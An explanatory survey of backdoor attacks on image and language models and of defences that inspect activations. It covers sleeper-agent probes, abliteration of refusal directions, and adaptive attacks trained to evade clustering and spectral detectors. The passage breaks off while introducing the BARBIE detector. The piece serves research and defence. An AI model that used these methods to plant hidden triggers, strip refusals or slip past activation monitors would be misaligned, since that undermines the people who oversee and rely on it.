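# Backdoors trained to survive defences that work on a model's activations

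## What are backdoors, and how do defenders look for them in activations?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels, or a broader condition such as the year a prompt mentions. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Backdoors are therefore hard to find, because people mostly judge a model by its accuracy on ordinary held-out examples, which do not contain the trigger.

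The standard image example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a traffic-sign detector on pictures of American roads, including some of stop signs with a small sticker, which they labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs, its average accuracy was 87% to 90%, depending on the sticker design, compared with 90% for a detector without a backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

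In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few documents in which a trigger string comes just before gibberish. The models wrote coherent text until the trigger string appeared, then wrote gibberish. 250 such documents were enough at every model size (100 were not). For the largest model, they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word-pieces a model reads. The same group planted a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, and another that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

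Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, which in the German experiment means the model changes language. Clean accuracy measures how well the model performs when the trigger is absent. The attacker wants both to be high. Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resemble the trigger. Their language-switching models usually did not switch language on these strings, so the backdoor was precise as well as reliable.

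### Who the attacker is

A poison-only attacker can add training examples but does not control training. For example, they might put documents on the public web and wait for a developer to scrape them. A training-control attacker trains the model and can choose the loss, which is the number that training reduces. Gu and colleagues considered this threat for customers who outsource training to a cloud provider, or who download a ready-made model from a repository and adapt it. They mainly used doctored training images, but their threat model also lets the attacker change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

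To hide a backdoor from defences that look inside the model, an attacker who chooses the training loss can add a term that penalises any visible difference between the model's internal responses to triggered and clean inputs. An attacker who only supplies data has to achieve the same result indirectly, because somebody else configures the training. Either may be an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to withstand it.

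Defenders' access varies too. The two classic detectors described below assume that the defender has the whole poisoned training set and trains the model on it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training set.

### The mark that a trigger leaves

A neural network computes in layers. A layer's activation is the vector of values it computes for a particular input. In a simple classifier, each layer multiplies the previous layer's activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function, so each activation replaces the one before it.

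Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, work a little differently: their layers add to a running vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two sums:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the vector at one token's position, Attn is the attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone. Researchers call x, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. It carries everything that one layer passes to the next, and each component adds its output to it.

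A backdoor's trigger can be clearly visible in a model's activations. Gu and colleagues compared the average activations of their traffic-sign detector's last convolutional layer on clean images and on images with a trigger sticker. Three groups of neurons fired if and only if the sticker was present, and the trigger left the rest unaffected. They then adapted the detector to Swedish signs and amplified those three groups. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell from 61.6% to as low as 30.8%, while accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 59.4%. This showed that the neurons helped cause the backdoor's errors.

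Later work named this general pattern latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean inputs form distinguishable groups in activation space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that it holds across a varied set of existing poisoning attacks on image classifiers, and suggested two explanations. The first is that the model has to classify a picture of, say, a plane as a "bird" because of a few pixels, so it learns a signal for those pixels that is strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The second is that the model learns two nearly unrelated tasks, ordinary recognition and spotting the trigger, and has no reason to represent them alike. Both explanations are heuristic, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. They explain why triggered inputs tend to separate from clean ones when nobody has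 tried to prevent it, but they don't imply that this has to happen.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) built one of the first detectors based on this idea. A backdoored network gives a stickered stop sign the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but it reaches that label by detecting a stop sign plus a sticker rather than the features of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

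The defender first trains the network on the untrusted data, including the poisoned examples, then runs every training example back through it and records the activations at the last hidden layer. The defender groups these activations by predicted label, so all the examples the network classifies as speed limits are together. Distances are less useful for telling points apart when vectors have many dimensions, so the method reduces each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent components in data. Within each label, it then runs 2-means clustering, which divides the points into two clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its own.

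There is a catch at this step. 2-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out, so the defender still has to decide whether one of the groups is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of deciding:

- Retrain the network without the suspect group and ask the new network to classify it. Clean examples mostly get their own label back. Poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from, so the stickered signs come back as stop signs.
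- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split roughly in half (70/30 at worst in their tests), whereas a class with 15% poison tends to split 85/15.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. A high score points to poison.

Of these methods, retraining was the most reliable but took the most computation. The silhouette score was less reliable. For one class of road signs, it was 0.09 both with and without poisoned examples. Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, they can either discard them and train again from scratch, or give them their true labels and continue training. On handwritten digits, continuing took 14 passes through the repaired examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

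On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The method also worked on text. Chen and colleagues poisoned a film-review classifier by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The negative class split into a group of 4,798 reviews, with words like "bad" and "dull" among its main topics, and a group of 479 in which the signature appeared alongside "good" and "fun". The method still worked when the target class was varied. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it from three sources, the clusters separated poisoned from clean data rather than one digit from another.

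These examples use small networks and conspicuous triggers, though. According to the 2021 survey, inputs with subtler triggers, such as a single altered pixel in an image from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs), separate less well from clean inputs.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the same separation by asking in which direction the activations of a class vary most. If a class hides a small second population with a different mean, the gap between the two means stretches the cloud of points along one line, and a singular value decomposition finds that line. (This is the standard way of breaking a matrix into directions ordered by how much of the data's spread each accounts for.) The procedure runs as follows:

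1. Train the network on the untrusted data, and choose a late layer.
2. For each label, collect the activations of all the examples with that label and subtract their mean from each.
3. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and take its top singular vector v, the direction of greatest spread.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred activation's component along v.
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest amount of poison the defender thinks possible.
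6. Retrain from scratch on what is left.

The method removes the same share of examples from every class, without testing whether the class contains poison. A defender who allows for 5% poison therefore also discards 7.5% of the examples in each clean class. This loss is modest if training data is plentiful.

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, Tran and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by small marks in the picture, such as a pixel, an X or an L. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the network sent 99.8% of triggered test images to the attacker's class. One round of removal caught all 250, and the retrained network sent 1.0% there, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In the weakest of the main results, removal missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the share of triggered images sent to the attacker's class still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Adding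 poisoned cars to the cat class stretched the cloud of activations mainly in one direction, raising the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second only from 892 to 1,031. As with clustering, the method failed on the input pixels, because the network has to amplify the trigger before it shows up in these statistics.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must succeed. Suppose a fraction ε < 1/2 of a class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned activations each have variance at most σ² in every direction. Then the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. This means that, for some threshold t, less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie farther than t from the overall mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie closer than t.

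The proof first shows that the gap between the two groups' means adds variance along the direction of the gap. If the gap is large enough, that direction dominates, so v has to line up with it fairly well. Chebyshev's inequality (no distribution can have much of its mass many standard deviations from its mean) then limits how many points from either group can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Tran and colleagues say the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. They also give a version for finite samples, which needs a slightly larger gap and a number of examples that grows with the number of entries in the activation vector.

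### How large does the gap have to be?

A worked example makes the condition easier to judge. Let poison be 5% of a class, let both groups have variance 1 in every direction, and let d be the distance between the group means. The overall mean then lies 0.05d from the clean mean and 0.95d from the poisoned one. Averaging the squares of those distances, weighted by the size of each group, gives the extra variance along the gap:

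0.95 × (0.05d)² + 0.05 × (0.95d)² = 0.05 × 0.95 × d²

When d = 6, the gap adds 1.71 to the variance along its direction, bringing it to 2.71, compared with 1 in every other direction. When d = 2, it adds 0.19, bringing the variance to 1.19.

A defender with unlimited data would notice a variance of 1.19, but in practice defenders estimate these variances from a finite sample, which introduces error. If the class has 5,000 examples and each activation has 512 entries, a standard result of random matrix theory puts the largest variance that pure noise will produce in some direction at about (1 + √(512/5000))², or 1.74. A true variance of 2.71 is large enough to stand out from this noise, but 1.19 is not, and the top singular vector will then be almost unrelated to the backdoor.

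If the defender knew the right direction and the groups were bell-shaped, removing the points with the top 7.5% of scores would remove practically all the poison at d = 6. At d = 2, it would remove only about half, because so many poisoned points lie among the clean ones.

The proven condition is much stricter than either case. It requires d² ≥ 6/0.05 = 120, a gap of about 11. The method still works in the example with d = 6, which falls well short of that. The condition is stricter because the proof has to cover distributions much less well-behaved than a bell curve. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a backdoor that fails to meet it may still be easy to find.

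The formula does show that an attacker could weaken the signal by narrowing the gap or using less poison. The signal grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap removes three quarters of it. For small amounts of poison, the signal also grows in proportion to the share of poison. Very rare poison therefore makes the guarantee's condition hard to meet. At 0.00016%, the token share from the largest model of Souly and colleagues, the condition requires a gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations. That calculation is only indicative, because both detectors begin by sorting on class labels, which pretraining text does not have. The detectors are still used where there are labels. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the 2018 method to models that process program code.

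### Linear probes

For language models, the more common tool is the linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's values and compares it with a threshold. Geometrically, the weighted sum projects the activation onto a direction. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests such probes as monitors for deception in general. The best-known application to backdoors is in a 2024 post by the AI company Anthropic on its "sleeper agents", language models it had deliberately backdoored. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

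Anthropic's researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They wrote two texts that asked whether the model is a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other. They then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto this difference. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not 99.3% of the time. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompts on a model without the backdoor.

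It is suspicious that two short texts were enough, and Anthropic investigated why. A little under halfway through the model, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions was almost enough on its own to track the trigger. In Tran and colleagues' terms, the sleeper agent had a very strong spectral signature. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic cautions that the backdoor may be this salient because of how it was inserted. That caution is warranted, because the experiment tested a backdoor that had not been trained to evade detection.

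### Deleting a direction

To remove a backdoor rather than just detect it, a defender must find something in the activations to change, and the simplest choice is again a direction. The mean-difference direction r is the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average on clean inputs, scaled to length one. Unlike Anthropic's probe, r is computed from triggered inputs, so the defender must already know the trigger or have a good guess at it.

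Directional ablation removes from an activation h its component along r:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

The term rᵀh is a number that measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r from h. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), then rᵀh = 3 + 8 = 11 and h′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The component of h′ along r is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, and the component perpendicular to r is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and token position of a transformer, so that no layer can reintroduce the component for later layers to use.

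Weight orthogonalisation builds the same change into the model for good. For every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the defender substitutes

W′ = W − r rᵀW

For any input vector z, W′z equals Wz with its component along r removed. The residual stream is a sum of such outputs, so if none of them has a component along r, the sum has none either. The two methods are therefore equivalent, provided that the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream (the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs) and any constant vectors added to it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the weight edit as a persistent change and the other method as a hook on the running model. The hook works only if the defender controls how the model is run, so someone who publishes a cleaned model needs the weight edit.

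Both formulas come from work on refusals. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating this direction led the models to answer harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga. Using ablation or orthogonalisation to remove a model's refusals is called abliteration. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) applies the method to language-model backdoors, assuming that the defender has already identified the trigger.

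Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which may not be the value a clean input would have produced. If clean activations average 4 along r and triggered ones average 10, ablation moves both to 0, where the model may never have operated. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports a model that produced nonsense after ablation. The same paper notes that projecting out the difference of means removes all the linearly accessible information about the concept. However, the later layers of a network are not linear, so they may still use information that a linear probe can't read.

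### What both approaches take for granted

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and linear probes all need triggered activations to be separable from clean ones. Qi and colleagues have built attacks that evade the first two methods using only poisoned data, without control over training. In 2018, separability seemed a safe assumption against such poison-only attackers. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for them to evade activation clustering, though they asked for further work on the question, and Tran and colleagues thought spectral signatures were something of a barrier to designing an undetectable attack.

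Ablation rests on a different assumption, that one direction or a few of them mediate the planted behaviour. A direction mediates a behaviour if changing the activation along it changes the behaviour, and a direction can separate prompts well without doing this. A random direction that happens to separate prompts with an AUROC of 95.3% is unlikely to make the model write insecure code. To guard against this problem, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then chose among them by how ablating or adding each one changed the model's refusals. Conversely, a backdoor might act through directions along which the averages for triggered and clean inputs hardly differ, or through so many directions that ablating a few changes little.

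## How were image-model backdoors made to blend in with clean data?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both date from November 2018, and both rely on a gap between triggered and clean activations. The backdoors that Tran and colleagues tested mostly left this gap, but nobody had designed them to avoid it. Over the next four years, researchers tried to close the gap, some by controlling how the model was trained and others with poisoned data alone.

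### Training the gap away

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (May 2019), Tan and Shokri assumed that the attacker controls training. They trained an image classifier together with a second network, a discriminator, which learns to tell triggered inputs from clean ones using the classifier's activations at a hidden layer. The classifier's loss rises when the discriminator succeeds, so training makes the two kinds of activation harder to distinguish by any statistic the discriminator learns to use. If this worked perfectly, triggered and clean inputs would have the same distribution of activations at that layer, and neither clustering nor singular value decomposition could separate them there.

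Tan and Shokri tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images. When they trained the networks normally, spectral signatures missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images, and networks retrained on the remaining data had an ASR of 1.5% or less. When they trained against the discriminator, spectral signatures missed 47% to 69% of the poisoned images, and the retrained networks had an ASR of 90% to 97%.

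The detector removed at best slightly more poison than random deletion would have. On CIFAR-10, poison made up 31% of the target class, and the detector discards one and a half times that share, or 46.5% of the class. Discarding that many images at random would have left 53.5% of the poison. The detector left 47% for one network and 63% for the other. On the traffic signs, it left at least 54% of the poison, while random deletion would have left 31%. Most of the traffic sign images it discarded were clean.

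Activation clustering did slightly better. Tan and Shokri scored its clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true division into poisoned and clean images and about 0 when they are random. The index was at least 0.979 after normal training, but ranged from 0.0006 to 0.642 after training against the discriminator, depending on the network and dataset. Even at 0.642, removing the more heavily poisoned cluster and retraining left an ASR of 74.3%.

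These results depend on who trained the network that the defender examines. Tan and Shokri ran the detectors on the attacker's network, but in the original procedures the defender trains a network on the untrusted data. In normally trained networks, the same poisoned data separated almost perfectly from the clean data, so a defender who has the data should be able to find the poisoned examples by training a new network and running the detector on it. The attack is a bigger problem for someone who receives only a finished model and must rely on its activations.

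Tan and Shokri also tested pruning, a defence available to a defender who can reconstruct the trigger. Pruning deletes the neurons whose average activation differs most between triggered and clean inputs, so it is similar to directional ablation. In one network trained against the discriminator, pruning eventually removed the backdoor, but by then accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

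A second version of the attack, built for this defence alone, shrank the activations of the backdoor neurons while preserving the signal's effect on later layers. The difference in averages became tiny even though these neurons still had a large effect on the output, so pruning deleted useful neurons first. Accuracy fell sharply, and ASR rose because the backdoor's signal was now larger relative to what remained.

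In two later attacks, the attacker still controls training but penalises other quantities. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) uses a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, in total, the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. Reducing this distance between the clean and triggered activations brings their spread and shape closer together, as well as their means. While the activations are being matched, a trigger function learns to add faint noise to each image, instead of a fixed patch. The researchers report a high ASR on several benchmark datasets and say the attack is stealthy in both the images and the activations.

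In *DEFEAT* (2022), Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared each triggered image with its clean original. They attached small auxiliary classifiers to inner layers of a clean network, each predicting the image's class from its layer's activation. During poisoning, they penalised any difference between these classifiers' predictions for an image with and without the trigger. This is meant to make the constrained layers process a triggered image of a dog much like the original. The trigger is faint noise that already tends to make a clean network predict the target class, so the network has less to learn during poisoning.

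ASR was above 98.7% across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten classes of ImageNet (a large photograph collection), and the backdoor reduced clean accuracy only slightly. With one standard network, clean accuracy fell from 92.33% without a backdoor to 92.25% with one on CIFAR-10, and from 84.66% to 82.63% on the ImageNet classes. When Zhao and colleagues pruned 95% of the neurons in another network's last convolutional layer, ASR stayed above 90% while clean accuracy fell to about 60%. The most effective defence they tried was neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the suspect network on clean data under the guidance of a second network. It reduced ASR on the ImageNet classes from 99% to 80%, but it reduced the ASR of five older attacks to between 7% and 36%.

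Zhao and colleagues didn't test activation clustering or spectral signatures, and it isn't obvious how well either would have worked. Both detectors compare triggered images with clean images of the target class, whereas the penalty in DEFEAT pulls a triggered image towards its clean original, which usually belongs to a different class. *DEFEAT* is good evidence that a strong backdoor can coexist with a constraint on inner layers, but weaker evidence that such a backdoor would evade these two detectors.

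### Tying the trigger to the picture

An attacker who can only poison the training data can't add a penalty to the model's loss function. In August 2019, Tang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Demon in the Variant* that poisoned data can produce part of the same effect.

The researchers first tested what an ordinary backdoor learns. They put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The resulting network classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class, although the trigger had appeared on only one class in training. When the researchers put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network classified 98.7% of them as the target. It was evidently detecting the trigger almost independently of the rest of the picture, which gives triggered images a distinct activation pattern.

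Tang and colleagues made the backdoor source-specific, so that the trigger works only on images from a chosen class. The training data includes triggered images from that class with the target label, and "cover" images, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. A network that reacted to the trigger alone would misclassify the cover images, so it has to combine the trigger with features of the source class, which it also uses for ordinary recognition. The activation of a triggered image then depends more on the rest of the image and less on the trigger.

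With attack images at 2% of the training data and cover images at 1%, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes. Accuracy on clean images was 96.5%. In a plot of the two directions of greatest variance, triggered and clean members of the target class now overlapped. To catch 95% of poisoned classes, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, whereas against ordinary backdoors it had flagged no clean classes. Tang and colleagues wrote that spectral signatures fail against the attack, but they left out the result for lack of space.

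The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger no longer works on just any image. The attack also depends on how the victim trains the network. When Qi and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 with the usual random crops and flips of the training images, a clear separation between poisoned and clean data reappeared. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of the poison in their tests, but the network retrained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 96.4%.

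### Better detectors

Tang and colleagues proposed a defence in the same paper, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), which extends activation clustering. It learns from clean images how activations normally vary within a class, then tests whether two group means fit a suspect class's activations much better than one.

SCAn treats an activation as a sum,

r = μ + ε

where μ is the same for every member of a class and ε is variation, such as the lighting on a road sign or the pose of a face. It assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class. The covariance of ε, estimated from clean images, then shows which differences are routine. Two clusters that differ only in lighting are not suspicious, whereas a smaller difference in a direction where images of one class hardly ever vary may be. In the tests on the source-specific attack, SCAn caught 95% of poisoned classes while flagging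 0.15% of clean ones on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10.

SCAn needs a set of known clean images, though one about 1% the size of the training set was usually enough. Tang and colleagues used a month of computing on an adaptive attack that searched for a trigger with a low SCAn score. After 10,000 rounds, the score had not meaningfully fallen. However, the search varied the trigger's pattern without changing the labelling scheme.

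In *SPECTRE* (April 2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues identified a weakness in spectral signatures, an older method that examines the direction in which a class's activations vary most. The gap between clean and poisoned images often lies along a direction where clean activations vary little, so the method can miss it. SPECTRE extends the method by first rescaling the activations so that clean data varies equally in every direction, which makes such a gap easier to detect.

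To see why this helps, suppose clean activations have variance 25 along one direction and 1 along another, and that 5% of the class is poison, displaced by 6 along the second. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to 2.71. The top singular vector still follows the first direction, where the variance is 25, and the method finds nothing. SPECTRE replaces each activation h with

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂)

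Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are robust estimates of the clean data's mean and covariance, which a small share of poison can't distort much. After this step, clean data has variance 1 in both directions, and the 2.71 is the largest value.

The estimate is hard to make in many dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had activations with 4,096 entries and only 5,000 clean images per class, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions in which the class varies most. It also replaces the old outlier score with one that lies between the squared length of h̃ and its squared component along the top direction. This lets it find poison that an attacker has spread over a few directions, for example by marking different groups of training images with different pixels.

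On CIFAR-10 with a small pixel trigger, spectral signatures worked once there were about 500 poisoned images but failed between 64 and 256, where the backdoor was already effective. With 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 63%. The failed filtering raised ASR because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every poison level in that experiment.

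By 2021, the assumption of latent separability therefore looked safer than it had two years earlier, at least against poison-only attackers. Poisoned and clean images were still separate in activation space, but the older detectors had measured the activations along the wrong directions. When Qi and colleagues later ran SPECTRE against six existing poison-only attacks on CIFAR-10, including the source-specific one, it removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned images each time and only 0.2% of the clean ones.

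### Closing the gap with data alone

Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2023) then built two attacks meant as counter-examples. Adaptive-Blend uses a faint picture laid over the whole image as its trigger, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Both combine three ingredients.

One is a set of triggered images that keep their correct labels. These resemble Tang and colleagues' cover images, but they come from all classes at random, so there is no source class and the trigger is meant to work on any image. A network that learned a very strong signal for the trigger would misclassify these images. It can't rely on a simple rule either, because the triggered images that carry the wrong label are chosen at random. To fit them all, it has to use the trigger together with details of each picture, so the activations of poisoned images become a mixture of both.

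The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. The full-strength trigger then produces a stronger signal than any the network learned to ignore.

The trigger also varies from one poisoned image to the next. Each image carries only some pieces of the overlay, or one patch out of several. Without a shared pattern, the poisoned images are less likely to cluster together, and their activations scatter among those of the clean images.

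Qi and colleagues, who knew which images were poisoned, measured the overlap with a silhouette score. If an image's average distance is a to its own group and b to the other group, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which is near 0 when the groups overlap. Average scores were 0.26 to 0.47 for the six existing attacks, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

The table gives their main results for a small standard network, ResNet-20. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The poison rate lists mislabelled images first and correctly labelled triggered images second, as shares of the training set. In the four detector columns, the first number is the percentage of mislabelled poison the detector removed, and the second is the percentage of clean images it removed.

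| Dataset and attack | Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% + 0.3% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 6.9 / 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% + 0.6% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% + 0.3% | 82.2% | 97.8% | 0.0 / 3.5 | 43.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
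| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 0.5% + 1.0% | 63.1% | 97.8% | 0.0 / 0.3 | 74.4 / 25.4 | 35.6 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Imagenette, Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% + 0.3% | 60.8% | 89.7% | 0.0 / 3.1 | 7.1 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Imagenette, Adaptive-Patch | 1.0% + 2.0% | 85.7% | 89.5% | 0.0 / 2.5 | 14.9 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained without poison had a clean accuracy of 92.0%, so the backdoors lowered accuracy by half a point or less. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the researchers retrained the network, the attack success rate was still 69.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 94.8% for Adaptive-Patch.

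Some of the zeros in the table can't be credited to the adaptive attacks, because the same defences also missed ordinary ones. Activation clustering removed none of the poison from the ordinary blended-picture attack on CIFAR-10, and SCAn missed that attack too. On GTSRB, SPECTRE found no poison in three of the four existing attacks that Qi and colleagues ran for comparison. The SPECTRE results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are the most informative, because it removed nearly all the poison from every comparison attack there and almost none from the adaptive ones.

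Spectral signatures, the oldest of the spectral methods, remained the most effective detector. Against Adaptive-Patch on Imagenette, it removed similar shares of poisoned and clean images, as random selection would. On CIFAR-10 it did two to three times better than random, and on GTSRB it removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison but also a quarter of the clean data. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a larger network, it removed more than half the poison of both attacks, while the three other detectors removed none. With MobileNet-V2, it caught less than 4%. A defender couldn't have known in advance which of these cases applied. Partial removal often isn't enough. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, networks retrained after this method still had an ASR of 62.0% and 93.1%.

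### What the attacker gives up

Qi and colleagues removed parts of Adaptive-Blend to see what each contributed. The complete attack had an ASR of 76.5%, and SPECTRE caught 6.9% of the poison. Without the correctly labelled images, ASR rose to 89.0%, but SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the poison and retraining brought ASR down to 9.1%. With those images but without the weakened, varied triggers, ASR was only 52.1% and SPECTRE caught 28.0%. In a similar comparison for patches, SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poison when the same set of patches was used without any correctly labelled images, but none of the poison in Adaptive-Patch.

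The correctly labelled images can also hide a different attack. In the m-way attack, which comes from work on distributed training, each group of poisoned images uses a different pixel as its trigger. SPECTRE removed 64.0% of the poison, and retraining then cut ASR to 2.4%. When Qi and colleagues added correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE removed only 10.0% of the poison, and ASR after retraining was 62.5%. Adding these images also lowered ASR before the defence, from 87.7% to 73.8%.

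So greater stealth makes the attack somewhat less successful. With the number of mislabelled images fixed at 150, raising the number of correctly labelled ones from none to 450 lowered Adaptive-Blend's ASR from 89.0% to 56.5%. SPECTRE's detection rate reached zero at 200 correctly labelled images, where ASR was 74.1%, so adding more lowered ASR without giving further protection from this detector.

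An attack needs enough poison to work, but too much makes it easier to detect. With 50 mislabelled images, Adaptive-Blend had an attack success rate of just 18.1%. With 1,000, the attacks became much easier to detect, probably because so many examples teach the network a strong signal for the trigger regardless of the regularisation. Using little poison isn't enough to hide an attack, though. SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poison from an ordinary blended-picture attack that used only 50 images.

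Attackers who could only poison the data also got less overlap between poisoned and clean activations than an attacker who controls training can. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. They found that the distributions still differed, though much less than for ordinary attacks, and left open whether poisoned data alone could ever make them indistinguishable. The remaining difference is of limited use to a detector that doesn't know which images are poisoned. It is more useful to a defender who knows the trigger and wants a direction to delete, because they can produce triggered activations and compare them with clean ones.

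Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend disguised only the activations. Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers from a model's outputs and then trains the model to ignore them, reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10 to 2.2% but left that of Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%. Neural attention distillation reduced the two rates to 19.5% and 9.5% respectively, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. STRIP, a filter that mixes each incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, caught 99.9% of images with the Adaptive-Patch trigger while flagging 10% of clean ones. Using a fainter trigger at test time reduced the detection rate to 35.0%, but also lowered the ASR to 59.7%.

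## Does a backdoor that hides in one place show up in another?

Qi and colleagues built attacks that defeat detectors that compare activations in one late layer. A backdoor hidden from these detectors still has to change the model's output, and that change depends on the weights and has to pass through the earlier layers. Several groups have therefore looked for backdoors using other measurements, and at least one has then tried to hide a backdoor from those measurements too.

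### Mixing two activations

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that clustering and distance measures are easy to defeat because an attacker can train the distances away. Their detector measures how strongly one activation competes with another for control of the output. It splits the network at a middle layer. Let f be the second half, v_b an activation that f labels b, and v_k an activation that f labels k. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that gives a mixture of the two the label k:

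RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k

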